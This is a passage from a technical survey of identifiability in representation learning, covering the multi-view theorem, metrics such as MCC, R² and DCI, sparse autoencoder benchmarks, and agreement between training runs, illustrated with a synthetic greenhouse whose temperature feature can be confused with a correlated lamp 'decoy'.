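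*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) turned this into a general impossibility theorem. Any two or more independent latents with a density can be replaced, in infinitely many ways, by new latents that have the same joint distribution but each depend on all the old ones almost everywhere. Suppose a method finds features that match the original latents one for one. The same data could have come from a world with the replacement latents, where those features would thoroughly mix the latents together. Because the method uses only the data, it must fail in one of the two worlds.

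The theorem rules out a guarantee of recovering the right latents, but a method may still succeed if it happens to be biased toward them and the world happens to have a structure that suits it. Locatello and colleagues conclude that a learner needs helpful assumptions about both. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets, and the random seed and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They found no way to pick out the good models without labels.

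In the greenhouse, a designer who generates readings by passing independent latents through a random nonlinear function therefore has no theoretical reason to expect a network trained on them to learn a temperature feature. The data must have some further property that distinguishes the true latents from alternatives that fit equally well.

### Several views of the same day

One way to break it is to show the learner several views of each day, such as two cameras, or a camera and a written log. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, proved what this makes possible when each view depends on only some of the latents. They make these assumptions:

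- The latents are continuous and may influence one another, but their joint density is smooth and positive almost everywhere, so no combination of values is ruled out.
- Each view is a smooth function of its own latents with a smooth inverse. Anyone who knew the function could work out all of those latents from the view.
- The learner sees the views of each day together, has unlimited data, and reaches the lowest possible training loss.

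Each view k gets its own encoder gₖ, a network that turns the view into a list of numbers between 0 and 1. In the basic theorem, the researcher knows how many latents all the views share and gives each encoder that many outputs. The training loss is

L = Σ E‖gₖ(xₖ) − gₖ′(xₖ′)‖ − Σ H(gₖ(xₖ))

The first sum adds up the distances between the encoders' outputs for each pair of views on the same day. The second adds up the entropy of each encoder's outputs, which is highest when the outputs are spread evenly over the available range. In practice, contrastive training approximates this loss by pulling together the outputs for views of the same day and pushing apart the outputs for different days.

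The first of the proof's three steps shows that the lowest possible loss is zero and that some encoders reach it. These encoders invert the mixing, keep only the shared latents, and convert them to percentiles with Darmois's construction, which is also the basis of the impossibility result.

Second, encoders that reach zero loss can depend only on shared latents. Suppose one encoder's output changed with the humidity, but another view did not depend on humidity. Changing the humidity would then change the first encoder's output but not the second's. Because the functions are smooth and every combination of latents can occur, the two outputs would disagree on a range of days with positive probability, so the loss would be above zero.

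Third, the outputs have to fill their range evenly, which prevents the encoders from discarding any part of the shared latents. The map from the shared latents to the outputs is therefore a smooth bijection, which is recovery in the blockwise class.

With many views, the researcher may want to recover the block shared by each group of views. Four views form 11 groups of two or more. A second theorem shows that one encoder per view can serve all the groups, using a set of switches to select the relevant outputs for each group. This theorem no longer requires the researcher to know the block sizes. Yao and colleagues concede that the required optimization is impractical, and they usually treat the block sizes as settings to tune.

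Once a learner has recovered two blocks, three rules give further blocks. Yao and colleagues call them an "identifiability algebra":

- The latents that the two blocks have in common are always recoverable. The proof treats the two learned representations as two new views and applies the theorem again.
- The part of the first block that lies outside the second is recoverable if it is independent of the common part.
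- All the latents in either block are recoverable together if the common part and the two leftover parts are mutually independent.

A test of the theory used six latents drawn from a normal distribution and four views, each of which passed five of the latents through a random invertible network. Only the first two latents were common to all four views. Encoders were trained for 100,000 steps, then scored by how well a flexible regression could predict each true latent from their outputs, using R², the share of the latent's variation that the prediction accounts for. When the latents were independent, R² was close to 1 for every shared latent and close to 0 for the others. Individual normal latents like these cannot be recovered from a single view, because rotating them leaves their distribution unchanged. Sharing latents across views rules out rotations that mix shared latents with unshared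 ones, but still allows rotations within a shared block.

Correlated latents are harder to score, because an output that contains only the shared latents can still partly predict the rest. In one such run, the true values of the two shared latents alone predicted the other four with R² between 0.32 and 0.71. The learned outputs gave very similar figures, as expected if they contained no further information about those four.

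The assumption that views share exactly the same values seems to matter. In an experiment with three rendered images of an object, the researchers had to choose the second and third images from a finite collection, so the shared values matched only approximately. R² for the object's hue never exceeded 0.32, even when all three images were supposed to share it. The researchers suspect that the imperfect matches caused the low score.

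### A greenhouse with three views

Suppose three panels of instruments observe the greenhouse and meet the theorem's assumptions. Besides temperature T and humidity H, the latents are soil wetness W and lamp brightness L, which is the decoy. Panel A depends on T, L and H, panel B on T, L and W, and panel C on T, H and W.

| Panels trained together | Latents they share |
|---|---|
| A and B | T and L |
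| A and C | T and H |
| B and C | T and W |
| A, B and C | T |

Training on all three panels isolates the temperature, and determines it more tightly than "up to a smooth bijection" suggests. The encoder's single output must be a one-to-one function of T and evenly spread between 0 and 1. The only two such functions are the percentile of the temperature and that percentile counted from the top. On any day the greenhouse can produce, maximizing the output therefore finds either the warmest candidate or the coldest.

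The first rule of the algebra gives the same answer from pairs of panels, since T is all that {T, L} and {T, H} have in common. The second rule would isolate the lamp from {T, L} if the lamp were independent of the temperature, but the lamp is a decoy and has to track the temperature, which is its target. The theorem therefore shows that a learner can recover the target by itself, but it guarantees recovery of the decoy only as part of a block that also contains the target.

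If panel C also registers the lamp, all three panels share both T and L, and the theorem guarantees recovery only of the pair, not of each variable separately. For example, one solution's first output is the percentile of T + L, and its second is the percentile of L among days with the same T + L. Its loss is zero because the panels agree exactly and the two outputs are evenly spread and independent.

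If T and L are standard normal variables with a correlation of 0.95, then T + L has a correlation of 0.987 with the temperature. The first output would therefore seem to measure temperature very well in tests on ordinary days, but a search could raise it by turning up the lamp. Similarly, when the hidden variables were bits and every corner of the greenhouse had light meters, the temperature and the lamp could be recovered only as a pair.

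### What changing the latents adds

A learner can also benefit from data from several conditions. Suppose that, in the earlier example where a rotation turned T and H into U and V, the temperature has a variance of 4 in summer instead of 1, while the humidity behaves as before and the two remain independent. U and V then have a correlation of 0.6 in summer. A learner that requires independent latents in both seasons can reject U and V, which it could not do with one season's data.

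Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch a proof that extends this to nonlinear mixing. They assume that the learner knows which season each day belongs to, and that the log density of each latent s in season τ has the form b(s) + λq(s), where only λ changes with the season. If two models fit the readings in every season, their log densities must match in each. These log densities include a complicated term for how the mixing stretches and squeezes space, but the term is the same in every season, so subtracting one season's equation from another's removes it and leaves a set of linear equations. If there are more seasons than latents and the seasons vary enough, the learned values of q are a linear transformation of the true ones. Results that recover latents up to an affine map usually come from this step. If the latents are independent overall, a final round of linear ICA reduces the remaining ambiguity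 to one unknown function per latent.

An experimenter can also intervene on the latents. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (Komanduri, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes hard interventions, which fix a variable at a constant regardless of its usual causes, from soft ones, which change how the variable depends on its causes. Holding the greenhouse at 20 degrees is a hard intervention, and adding insulation is a soft one.

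*Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) shows how few experiments a learner may need. It assumes that the readings are a noiseless linear mixture of d latents, which may influence one another linearly. Each experiment holds several latents fixed, and the learner isn't told which. For any two latents, one experiment must fix the first and leave the second free, and another must do the reverse. The learner also needs data from the undisturbed system at two noise levels, and the ratio between the levels must differ from latent to latent.

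With six latents, four experiments are enough if each latent is fixed in a different pair of them. If the temperature is fixed in the first and second, it varies in the third and fourth. Every other latent is fixed in at least one of the third and fourth, so the temperature is the only latent that varies in both. Each latent shifts the readings in its own direction, and the only direction of variation those two experiments share is the temperature's. The learner can find that direction from the readings alone.

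The number of such pairings grows quickly with the number of experiments, so six experiments can separate 20 latents and 13 can separate more than 1,000. Fixing one latent at a time takes a number of experiments proportional to d, the number of latents. In general, the method of Lee and colleagues needs a number proportional to log d, which is the best possible order even when every latent is visible. It recovers each latent up to order and scale, the strictest class in the table, along with the causal links between the latents and which latents each experiment fixed. The bound on the error in the estimated directions shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the amount of data, so halving it takes about four times as much data. The only earlier bound that Lee and colleagues know of for this setting shrinks as the inverse fourth root, so halving it would take sixteen times as much.

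The previous result assumes linear mixing. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) allows smooth invertible nonlinear mixing and soft interventions on unknown groups of latents. Its method still recovers the full causal graph, but each learned feature may mix a latent with those of its causes that also directly affect everything the latent directly affects. The method also needs more varied data. Its conditions require eight environments even for two latents joined by one causal link.

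In a greenhouse with only T and L, the direction of that link affects what the learned temperature feature contains. If the temperature sets the lamp's brightness, the lamp is a decoy and the temperature has no causes among the latents. By the theorem, the temperature feature then depends on the temperature alone, provided that the training data contain enough variation in how the temperature and lamp are related. If the lamp warms the air, the feature may also depend on the lamp.

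### How the guarantees compare with natural latents

The theories of natural latents and identifiability both describe when different learners should end up with the same concepts, but they compare different things.

| | Natural-latent theorem | Multi-view theorem |
|---|---|---|
| What it compares | One agent's latent with another's | A learned representation with the true latents |
| Main assumptions | The agents make the same predictions; both latents mediate and one is redundant | Continuous latents, invertible views, unlimited data, perfect training |
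| Noise in the readings | Allowed, at the cost of a larger error | Allowed only if each view reveals its own noise exactly |
| What it guarantees | The redundant latent is nearly a function of the other agent's latent | The encoders recover exactly the shared block, up to a smooth bijection |
| How to find the latent | Not specified | Minimize a stated loss |

Neither theorem covers the other's standard cases. The natural-latent theorem applies to the earlier greenhouse example, but the multi-view theorem does not, for two reasons. First, the five thermometers in a corner each have their own error, so their readings depend on six hidden quantities, the temperature and the five errors. Five readings can't determine six quantities, so the corner isn't an invertible view. Second, the multi-view theorem requires continuous hidden variables, and the hidden bits aren't continuous.

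If views overlap and each is invertible, the shared latents are redundant, because they can be computed from any single view. They may not be a mediator, however. In the first three-panel greenhouse, the temperature is redundant across the panels, but it is not a mediator because panels A and B also share the lamp. The natural-latent theorem then guarantees only that any mediator contains the temperature. Multi-view training isolates the temperature because the loss penalizes encoding anything that one of the panels lacks.

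The two theories agree in one important case. The block shared by two invertible views is an exact natural latent, as *Natural Latents* defines the term, if, given the block, the other variables that affect one view are independent of those that affect the other.

Two views overlap when the program feeds the same latent into both. Redundancy depends on the statistics of the readings, so it can also occur without overlap. Suppose one view depends only on the temperature and another only on the lamp. The views share no planted latent, so the multi-view theorem has nothing to recover. But if the lamp copied the temperature perfectly, anyone could compute the temperature from either view. Yao and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that every combination of latents can occur.

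In practice, the two are hard to distinguish. With a correlation of 0.95, the temperature's percentile and the lamp's differ by only about 0.07 on average, compared with 0.33 for two unrelated percentiles. A researcher who wrongly assumed that these two views shared one latent, and gave each encoder one output, would see a low loss and might well conclude that training had worked. A designer should therefore record which views each planted latent feeds into and how well each view predicts it.

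### Where the guarantees stop

All these guarantees apply only to readings that the data-generating process produces. Yao and colleagues average their loss over that process and prove that the encoders agree with probability 1 under it. Ng and colleagues likewise count two models as equivalent if they match over the range of readings observed in each environment. Optimization can leave that range in two ways.

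The first is to choose a combination of latents that is possible but hardly ever occurs. With a correlation of 0.95, consider a day on which the temperature is two standard deviations below average and the lamp two above. Its probability density is about 10⁻³⁵ times that of an average day. The multi-view theorem formally covers this day, because its density is positive, but no training set will contain one like it, so an encoder could be badly wrong there with no visible effect on its loss. A designer can extend the range by adding training days on which someone sets the lamp at random. This helps to identify the temperature, but it also makes the test easier, because training data that separate the lamp from the temperature make the lamp a much weaker decoy.

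The second is to produce readings that no combination of latents could cause. Suppose a panel has two perfect thermometers, with readings x₁ and x₂. One network computes x₁ + 100(x₁ − x₂) and another computes x₁ − 100(x₁ − x₂). The two readings are equal on any day the greenhouse can produce, so both networks output the exact temperature. Both satisfy the multi-view theorem once their outputs are converted to percentiles, and no test on ordinary data can distinguish them. If a search raises x₁ alone by one degree, the first network's output rises by 101 degrees and the second's falls by 99, although the temperature has not changed.

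## Measuring whether a model has recovered a planted variable

The theorems about recovery assume unlimited data and perfect training, and no real network has either, so researchers have to measure whether a particular network has learned the temperature. In a synthetic greenhouse, the true temperatures are on record and can be compared with the network's features. But the usual scores for this comparison can be nearly perfect for a network that has learned the wrong thing.

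### Three common scores

Suppose a greenhouse has two planted latents, temperature T and lamp brightness L, both standard normal. For each day in a sample, the experimenter has the true values of T and L and those of the network's learned features.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) starts from the correlation of every latent with every feature, ignoring signs. It pairs each latent with a different feature, using whichever pairing gives the highest total, and averages over the pairs. For d latents z and learned features ẑ,

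MCC = (1/d) × max over pairings π of Σⱼ |corr(zⱼ, ẑ_π(j))|

A score of 1 means that each latent has its own feature, identical to it apart from scale, sign and an added constant. A variant correlates ranks instead of values, so a feature such as T³ also counts as a match.

The R² of a linear probe is a looser measure of recovery. The probe is a linear regression that predicts one latent from all the features together. The experimenter fits it on some days and computes R², the share of the latent's variation it explains, on other days. R² averaged over latents is 1 whenever weighted sums of the features reproduce every latent exactly, even if each feature mixes many latents.

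DCI disentanglement (the letters stand for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness) measures whether each feature helps to predict only one latent. The experimenter trains one probe per latent and records how heavily each probe relies on each feature. Dividing feature i's importances by their sum gives a set of shares pᵢ, and the feature's score is

Dᵢ = 1 − H(pᵢ) / log d

where H is the entropy. The overall score averages over the features, giving more weight to those on which the probes rely more. A feature used only to predict the temperature gets 1, one used equally for both latents gets 0, and a 90–10 split gives 0.53.

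The table shows the three scores for three imaginary networks, first with T and L unrelated and then with the correlation of 0.95 that makes the lamp a good decoy. For DCI, importance is the size of a linear probe's weights.

| The network's two features | MCC, unrelated | MCC, correlated | R², unrelated | R², correlated | DCI, both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2T and −L | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
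| T + 0.5L and L + 0.5T | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| T + L and a copy of it | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.00 |

The first network is the result the experimenter wants. The second mixes the latents, but a probe can still separate them. The third has irreversibly lost the information needed to tell temperature from lamp. When a decoy is present, MCC barely distinguishes the three networks.

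### Encoders written by hand

A trained network can score badly because the training failed or because the metric is flawed. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) removed this ambiguity by writing each encoder as a formula applied to the true latents instead of training it, usually with five latents and 1,000 samples. They therefore knew exactly what each encoder had recovered and could attribute any wrong score to the metric. Of the 62 conference papers they reviewed, 25 relied on MCC, nine on R² and two on DCI.

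Correlated latents did the most damage to MCC, which gave scores as high as 0.97 to encoders that mixed the latents together. For a symmetric mixture like the second network in the table, with features T + εL and L + εT and a correlation of ρ between the latents, Joshi and colleagues derived the correlation between each feature and its own latent:

(1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ)

For ε between 0 and 1, this value is lowest at ρ = −ε and approaches 1 as ρ approaches either 1 or −1. The encoder is fixed, so the change comes entirely from the environment. DCI errs in the opposite direction, falling close to zero for moderate mixing even though no information is lost.

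In another test, the encoder keeps one of ten independent latents and discards the rest. It gets a perfect MCC, because the metric averages only over matched pairs. DCI can be perfect too, because no feature predicts the nine lost latents, so they have no importance and drop out of the weighted average. The proof for DCI assumes unlimited data, and the paper is inconsistent about finite samples. Its summary figure reports a perfect DCI score with nine latents gone, while the caption of a later plot describes a steady decline. R² is about 0.1, which correctly reflects that only one of the ten latents was kept.

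False positives can also arise by chance, because with many features and few labelled samples, some feature will happen to correlate with the temperature. When the features were random numbers, MCC was about 0.3 with one feature for every ten samples and 0.83 with one for every two. Joshi and colleagues advise distrusting MCC once there is more than one feature per ten samples. That rule looks too crude for large networks, because their approximation for the score of m random features on n samples, √(2 ln m / n), hardly depends on m once m is large. It gives only 0.2 for 4,096 features and 400 samples, although it also understates the scores in their small experiments (0.48 where they observed 0.83). Running random features through the same scoring code is a safer way to measure the score expected by chance.

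### Linked and redundant latents

These failures matter more here than in most uses of the metrics, because a designer who plants a decoy deliberately correlates it with the target. The natural-latent conditions also require that the target can be inferred from every part of the greenhouse, so a network may represent it several times.

Suppose a network has one temperature unit per corner, and each unit has a correlation of 0.9 with the true temperature and independent errors. One-to-one matching gives the network a score of 0.9, but the average of the four units has a correlation of 0.97. Exact copies don't lower any of the three scores, but problems arise when a latent is split across several features that each capture only part of it. Joshi and colleagues built encoders that split each latent in this way, for example into its sine and cosine. MCC fell from about 0.85 with two features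 per latent to 0.65 with ten, although the features together still determined every latent. In contrast, DCI rose with extra features for encoders that mixed all the latents linearly, from 0.42 with 1.5 features per latent to 0.80 with ten.

Some latents are linked by an exact formula. The paper's example is an electrical circuit with four quantities: temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Resistance depends only on temperature, and voltage is current times resistance, so only two of the four can vary freely. A network that represents temperature and current has therefore kept all the information. A probe can predict resistance, which depends on only one other quantity, so R² counts it as recovered. In the experiments, however, even a flexible probe failed to find relationships that involved two other latents, so R² penalized encoders that had kept all the information. DCI can also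 penalize a perfect encoder. If one latent is the cube of another, a flexible probe can predict either latent from either feature, and the encoder scores below 1.

The right score therefore depends on the world.

| World | Score to prefer | What misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Independent latents, one feature for each | Any of the three | Little, given enough samples |
| Target and decoy correlated | R², repeated on days that set the two independently | MCC rises with the correlation; DCI punishes mild mixing |
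| One latent a function of one other | R² with a flexible probe | DCI marks down a perfect encoder |
| One latent a function of several others | R² on the freely varying latents only | All three misjudge what is missing |
| More features than latents | Several scores, next to a network with one feature per latent | MCC misses split latents; DCI rewards mixing |
| Binary latents | The entropy left in the latent once the feature is known | The hand-built tests did not cover discrete latents |

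Joshi and colleagues recommend R² for correlated latents, and this is sound for encoders that keep all the latents. But R² needs to be supplemented with another measure because it can stay high when an encoder loses a latent. The third network in the first table has lost one, yet its R² is still 0.98 because the surviving mixture predicts both T and L.

The experimenter can reveal the loss by generating days on which the program sets the temperature and the lamp independently. On these days, T + L accounts for only half of the temperature's variation. If the feature scores low, it may be responding to the lamp, or the network may be behaving erratically on unfamiliar days. A search could exploit either problem.

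### An optical bench with known inputs

While hand-built encoders test the metrics, *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) tests the learning methods on a physical device whose hidden variables the researchers controlled. The device is a tunnel with a coloured light source at one end, a camera at the other, and two rotating polarizers in between. The brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two polarizers serve as the five planted latents. The observations are the camera images and the readings from sensors along the tunnel, which record light intensity, electric current and the polarizer angles.

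Causal representation learning tries to recover such hidden causes from data, often guided by identifiability theorems. Gamella and colleagues chose one method from each of three families. They drew the inputs from distributions that fitted each method's assumptions, which left the physics between inputs and observations as the main possible cause of failure. They also built a noise-free simulator of the tunnel and repeated every test on its output.

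The first method was contrastive, comparing undisturbed data with data from interventions on each input. It received 60,000 images, 10,000 from each of six conditions. Its MCC was 0.285 on the real images and 0.891 on the simulated ones. Noise probably explains the lower score on real images, since the method's implementation assumes that the inputs determine the image exactly. The 0.891 may overstate how well the method recovered the inputs. The inputs influenced one another and so were correlated, which can inflate MCC. An average over five latents can also be high when one is poorly recovered. For example, four perfect matches and one of 0.4 would give 0.88.

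The next method tested was the multi-view method of Yao and colleagues, whose theorem guarantees recovery of whatever the views share. It recovered the three colours from the images and the light sensors, even though this pair of views violated one of the theorem's assumptions. R² for the colours was roughly 0.65 to 0.9 across a search over training settings. The method failed on the polarizer angles, which should have been easier because the second view was a sensor that measures the angle almost directly. R² for the first angle was mostly between 0.3 and 0.4. Results on the simulated data were similar.

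CITRIS, the last of the three, learns from sequences labeled with the input that the experimenters changed at each step. After training on 80,000 steps, it had learned features that barely predicted the inputs assigned to them, with an average R² of 0.09 on the real data and 0.12 on the simulated data.

The images contained the information needed to predict the true inputs. A small network trained with the true inputs as labels predicted them from new images with an R² of 0.976. When the image encoder from the multi-view experiment was retrained with labels, it reached an R² of 0.993 on the angles it had previously missed.

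Gamella and colleagues distinguish two explanations for such failures: either the real system violates the theorem's assumptions, or the optimization never reaches the solution that the theorem describes. The contrastive method succeeded on simulated data, which points to the first explanation. The other two methods failed on both simulated and real data, so either explanation is possible, as is too little data or an unsuitable architecture. In the greenhouse, each trained network therefore needs checking, even when a theorem applies in principle.

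### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

The networks discussed so far each had a short list of features to check. A larger network computes thousands of numbers, and a planted latent may correspond to a direction in its activations rather than a single unit. These directions are harder to find when the network uses superposition, which means it represents more features than its activations have dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. At most 100 directions in a 100-dimensional space can all be at right angles, but thousands can fit if they overlap slightly. The features interfere little with each other if only a few are active at once.

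An activation vector x is then a sum of feature directions f, each multiplied by how strongly that feature is active:

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

with most of the a's equal to zero. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to undo this packing. Its encoder turns x into a long list of numbers z that are mostly zero, and its decoder multiplies each number by a learned direction d and adds up the results to get a reconstruction x̂. In the standard version, training minimizes

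‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zⱼ|

where λ sets how strongly training favours small and zero values of z. Other versions cap the number of active units directly. If training works, each learned direction matches a true one.

In the proposed test, an SAE's units would be natural candidates for the learned feature that the search maximizes. Nobody knows the true directions in a language model, so researchers often judge an SAE by its explained variance, the share of the variation in x that the reconstruction reproduces. They can test how reliable this measure is on synthetic activations, where the true directions are known.

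### Good reconstruction with little recovery

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the planted features and made each activation vector from about 20 of them. To favor the SAEs, they matched these numbers, using 3,200 units and a target of 20 active at a time. A planted feature counted as found if some learned direction had a cosine similarity with it above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The best match among 3,200 random directions would be only about 0.35.

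Three of the four SAE designs explained about 67 percent of the variance but found almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, found 3 of 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9 percent. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict cap on active units for every sample, whereas BatchTopK enforces its cap only on average across a batch. When some features were common and others rare, as in real models, all four designs explained 71 percent of the variance. TopK found 43 percent of the features, and the other three found between 7 and 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common.

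A follow-up experiment on real language models compared ordinary sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with deliberately weakened versions, including some whose decoder directions had to stay close to their random starting values. These scored 0.87 for how easily another model could describe their units, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. On editing facts in the model's output, they scored 0.73, and fully trained SAEs scored 0.72. Because SAEs with nearly random decoder directions can do this well, high scores on these tests don't establish that an SAE has found the true features.

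The planted features in that experiment were independent of one another. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger and more realistic benchmark, *SynthSAEBench*, with 16,384 planted features in 768 dimensions. Its features can be correlated, and 10,880 of them form trees in which a specific feature, like "golden retriever", can be active only if its parent, like "dog", is active too. The researchers gave the SAEs only 4,096 units, too few to find every feature, reasoning that SAEs for language models also have fewer units than there are features.

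Chanin and Garriga-Alonso scored each SAE unit on how well its activity matched that of its closest planted feature, using F1, a measure that combines missed detections and false alarms. The best design, Matryoshka, reached about 0.88, although it was poor at reconstruction. Supervised probes on the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974, so the activations contained information that the SAEs did not isolate. Matching Pursuit had the best reconstruction but was poor at finding features, so choosing an SAE by explained variance, which measures reconstruction, would have been misleading. When the features were packed into fewer dimensions, Matching Pursuit's reconstruction improved while its recovery of the features got worse.

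An SAE can reconstruct its inputs almost perfectly and still fail to recover the planted features. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) trained 200 SAEs on planted features nested inside one another and got no full recoveries. The typical best match had a cosine similarity of 0.5 to 0.7, below the required 0.95. Theory for a simple two-feature case predicts that the best solution merges nested features, but none of the 200 runs did that either. Training apparently settled on a solution other than the theoretical optimum, as it may also have done for two of the methods in the light tunnel.

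These studies also define recovery differently. The MCC described earlier averages correlations between values, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's MCC averages cosine similarities between matched directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, treats directions and values as separate parts of a representation that need separate tests, and warns that the matching rule affects the recovery percentage. That rule also differs among these studies. Korznikov and colleagues let several planted features share one learned direction, which one-to-one matching doesn't allow.

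Chanin (2026) used the same synthetic features in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* to check the tests that researchers run on real models. Among 35 trained SAEs, the direction-based MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. But probes that read 16 SAE units detected single planted features with over 99 percent accuracy for almost every SAE, so probe accuracy barely differed between good and mediocre SAEs. Another common test removes the units associated with a misleading cue and measures how much a biased classifier improves. On this test, a perfect SAE built from the true features ranked below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

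Even a perfect match in direction does not show that a feature has any causal effect. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) found that up to 77 percent of the features that a degraded SAE appeared to recover were causally inert. In an excellent SAE, 9 percent were inert, and some inert features had a cosine similarity of almost exactly 1.

### A checklist before optimization

These results suggest some checks for each trained network before any search begins:

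1. Train a supervised model to predict each planted latent from the readings. If it fails, the readings may not contain the latent, and there is no point in looking for it inside an unsupervised network.
2. List the exact formulas that link the planted latents, and score only those that can vary freely. State which transformations count as recovery, and choose the score to match.
3. Run random features and a perfect set of features through the same scoring code. A usable score puts the first near the bottom and the second at the top.
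4. Report the score of every latent separately, above all the target's, and the score of the single feature that the search will maximize. A high R² for the whole network shows only that the information is somewhere inside it.
5. Score that feature on ordinary days and again on days that set the target and the decoy independently. Gamella and colleagues scored CITRIS on independently drawn inputs for a similar reason.
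6. Change the temperature in the program while holding the lamp fixed, then do the reverse, and record how far the feature moves each time. If the claim is that the network uses the feature, change the feature inside the network as well and see whether its predictions change.
7. Choose the feature and fix its sign on one set of days, and measure its accuracy on another. Write down the pass mark beforehand.

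The experimenter should use the fifth and sixth checks to describe features, not to exclude them. Excluding every feature that also responds to the lamp would remove the cases most needed for comparing shared and model-specific features.

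## Separating shared features from model-specific ones

A network's temperature feature may depend on chance details of one training run, even if it has passed every check so far. To find out, the experimenter has to train more networks and look for the same feature in each. That requires a definition of "the same feature", a way to find it in each network, and a decision about how much the networks should differ.

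### Agreement between runs and agreement with the world

Researchers have often used the word "identifiable" both for networks that agree with one another and for networks that agree with the truth. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, separate the two and allow each a margin of error. Let f and f′ be the representations from two training runs that both reach the lowest possible loss. The model is statistically near-identifiable, up to some class of transformations, if for every such pair a transformation h in the class gives

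‖f(x) − h(f′(x))‖ ≤ ε for almost every input x

Structural near-identifiability compares each run with the true latents u instead:

‖h(f(x)) − u(x)‖ ≤ ε for almost every input x

If h can only rotate, reflect or shift, two runs within ε of the truth are within 2ε of each other. But two runs that are close to each other can both be far from the truth.

The main theorem splits a network into an encoder, which produces the representation, and a decoder, which turns it into an output. Suppose training always leads to the same outputs. Then applying one run's decoder and undoing the other's converts the first representation into the second. If both decoders roughly preserve distances, so does the conversion, and a map that preserves distances exactly can only rotate, reflect or shift. The bi-Lipschitz constant, 1 + L, measures the distortion: a decoder stretches or shrinks short distances by at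 most that factor. The theorem also needs smooth, invertible decoders and representations that fill a region without gaps or dents. It then gives

ε = c √(2L + L²) Δ

where Δ is the diameter of the representation and c depends only on its number of dimensions.

The bound is very loose. In three dimensions c is about 18.8, so for decoders that distort distances by at most 1 percent, ε is 2.7 times the diameter, which rules out nothing. Reducing ε to a tenth of the diameter would require an L of about 0.000014. The theorem gives a reason to expect more agreement from decoders that distort less, but it is less useful for predicting how much more.

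Even a perfect result would leave a rotation, which can turn temperature and humidity into two mixtures of both. To remove it, Nelson and colleagues first make each representation's features uncorrelated and equal in variance, then choose its axes with independent component analysis (ICA). ICA requires only one network at a time. If it converges well, two nearly matching networks should get nearly the same axes, apart from order and sign.

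In practice, ICA removes part of the rotation. For two training runs of Pythia-160M, a small language model, reordering features and flipping signs alone left an average mismatch of 21.9 percent of the representation's diameter. The best rotation reduced the mismatch to 15.0 percent. ICA reduced it to 20.2 percent, about a quarter of the possible gain. It achieved 40 percent of the gain for a pair of image classifiers and up to 59 percent for masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of an image. All these figures come from the networks' training data, so they might be worse on new data.

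Nelson and colleagues also tested structural recovery on four image datasets with known factors. In theory, recovery should work if the factors are independent and not normally distributed, the process that generates the images nearly preserves distances, and the network reconstructs the images perfectly. They scored how close each feature came to encoding a single factor, on a scale from 0 to 1. A plain autoencoder averaged 0.39, and adding ICA raised the average to 0.65. On the one dataset of real photographs, ICA raised the score only from 0.42 to 0.44.

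### Agreeing on the wrong variable

In one of the paper's examples, people agree on a wrong answer because they all fit a straight line to data from a curve. Suppose y = x² and x is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Everyone with enough data will then fit the line y = x − 1/6, but at x = 10 this line gives about 9.8, while the curve gives 100.

An equivalent case in the greenhouse uses five thermometers and five light meters, all with equally large errors, and a linear network that must reproduce all ten readings from a single hidden unit. The best such unit follows the direction in which the readings vary most. By symmetry, this is T + L, temperature plus lamp brightness. The unit tracks temperature closely on ordinary days, but it responds just as much to the lamp. Every successful run finds the same direction, up to scale, so training more networks would not reveal the mistake of treating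 the unit as a measure of temperature alone.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic and propose using agreement between training runs as a stand-in for recovery when the true features are unknown. They planted 16 random directions in eight dimensions, with three active at a time, and trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find them. TopK SAEs matched the planted directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for standard SAEs. During training, agreement among five runs followed much the same curve as agreement with the planted directions.

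A theorem explains why runs that agree with each other can also be correct. If no two different combinations of at most k directions give the same sum, then with enough data, only one set of directions, up to order and scale, can explain every data point with k of them. Runs that reach this solution agree because they have all found the true directions. But the test was favourable, because the SAEs had exactly as many units as there were planted directions and the researchers gave TopK the true number of active ones. The 0.63 is also less impressive than it looks, since a rough calculation gives about 0.6 for 16 random directions matched in the same way.

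Outside such favourable conditions, failure can be reproducible too. After none of the 200 runs recovered a full set of planted features, Plascencia ran 3,300 more with a standard training method. Reconstruction was again near-perfect but used the wrong directions. Consistent behaviour across runs is therefore weak evidence of recovery, although the runs may not all have chosen the same wrong directions.

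In a synthetic environment, researchers can directly measure both how well learned features match the planted ones and how well they match features from other runs. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) makes both comparisons with the same matching rule and the same scores. The greenhouse experiment should do the same, giving each feature one score for how widely networks share it and another for how well it tracks the temperature.

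### Similar outputs, different representations

Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem assumes that two agents make the same predictions, and Nelson and colleagues' theorem assumes the same outputs. Separately trained networks meet these conditions only approximately. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) asked whether approximate agreement is enough to make representations similar.

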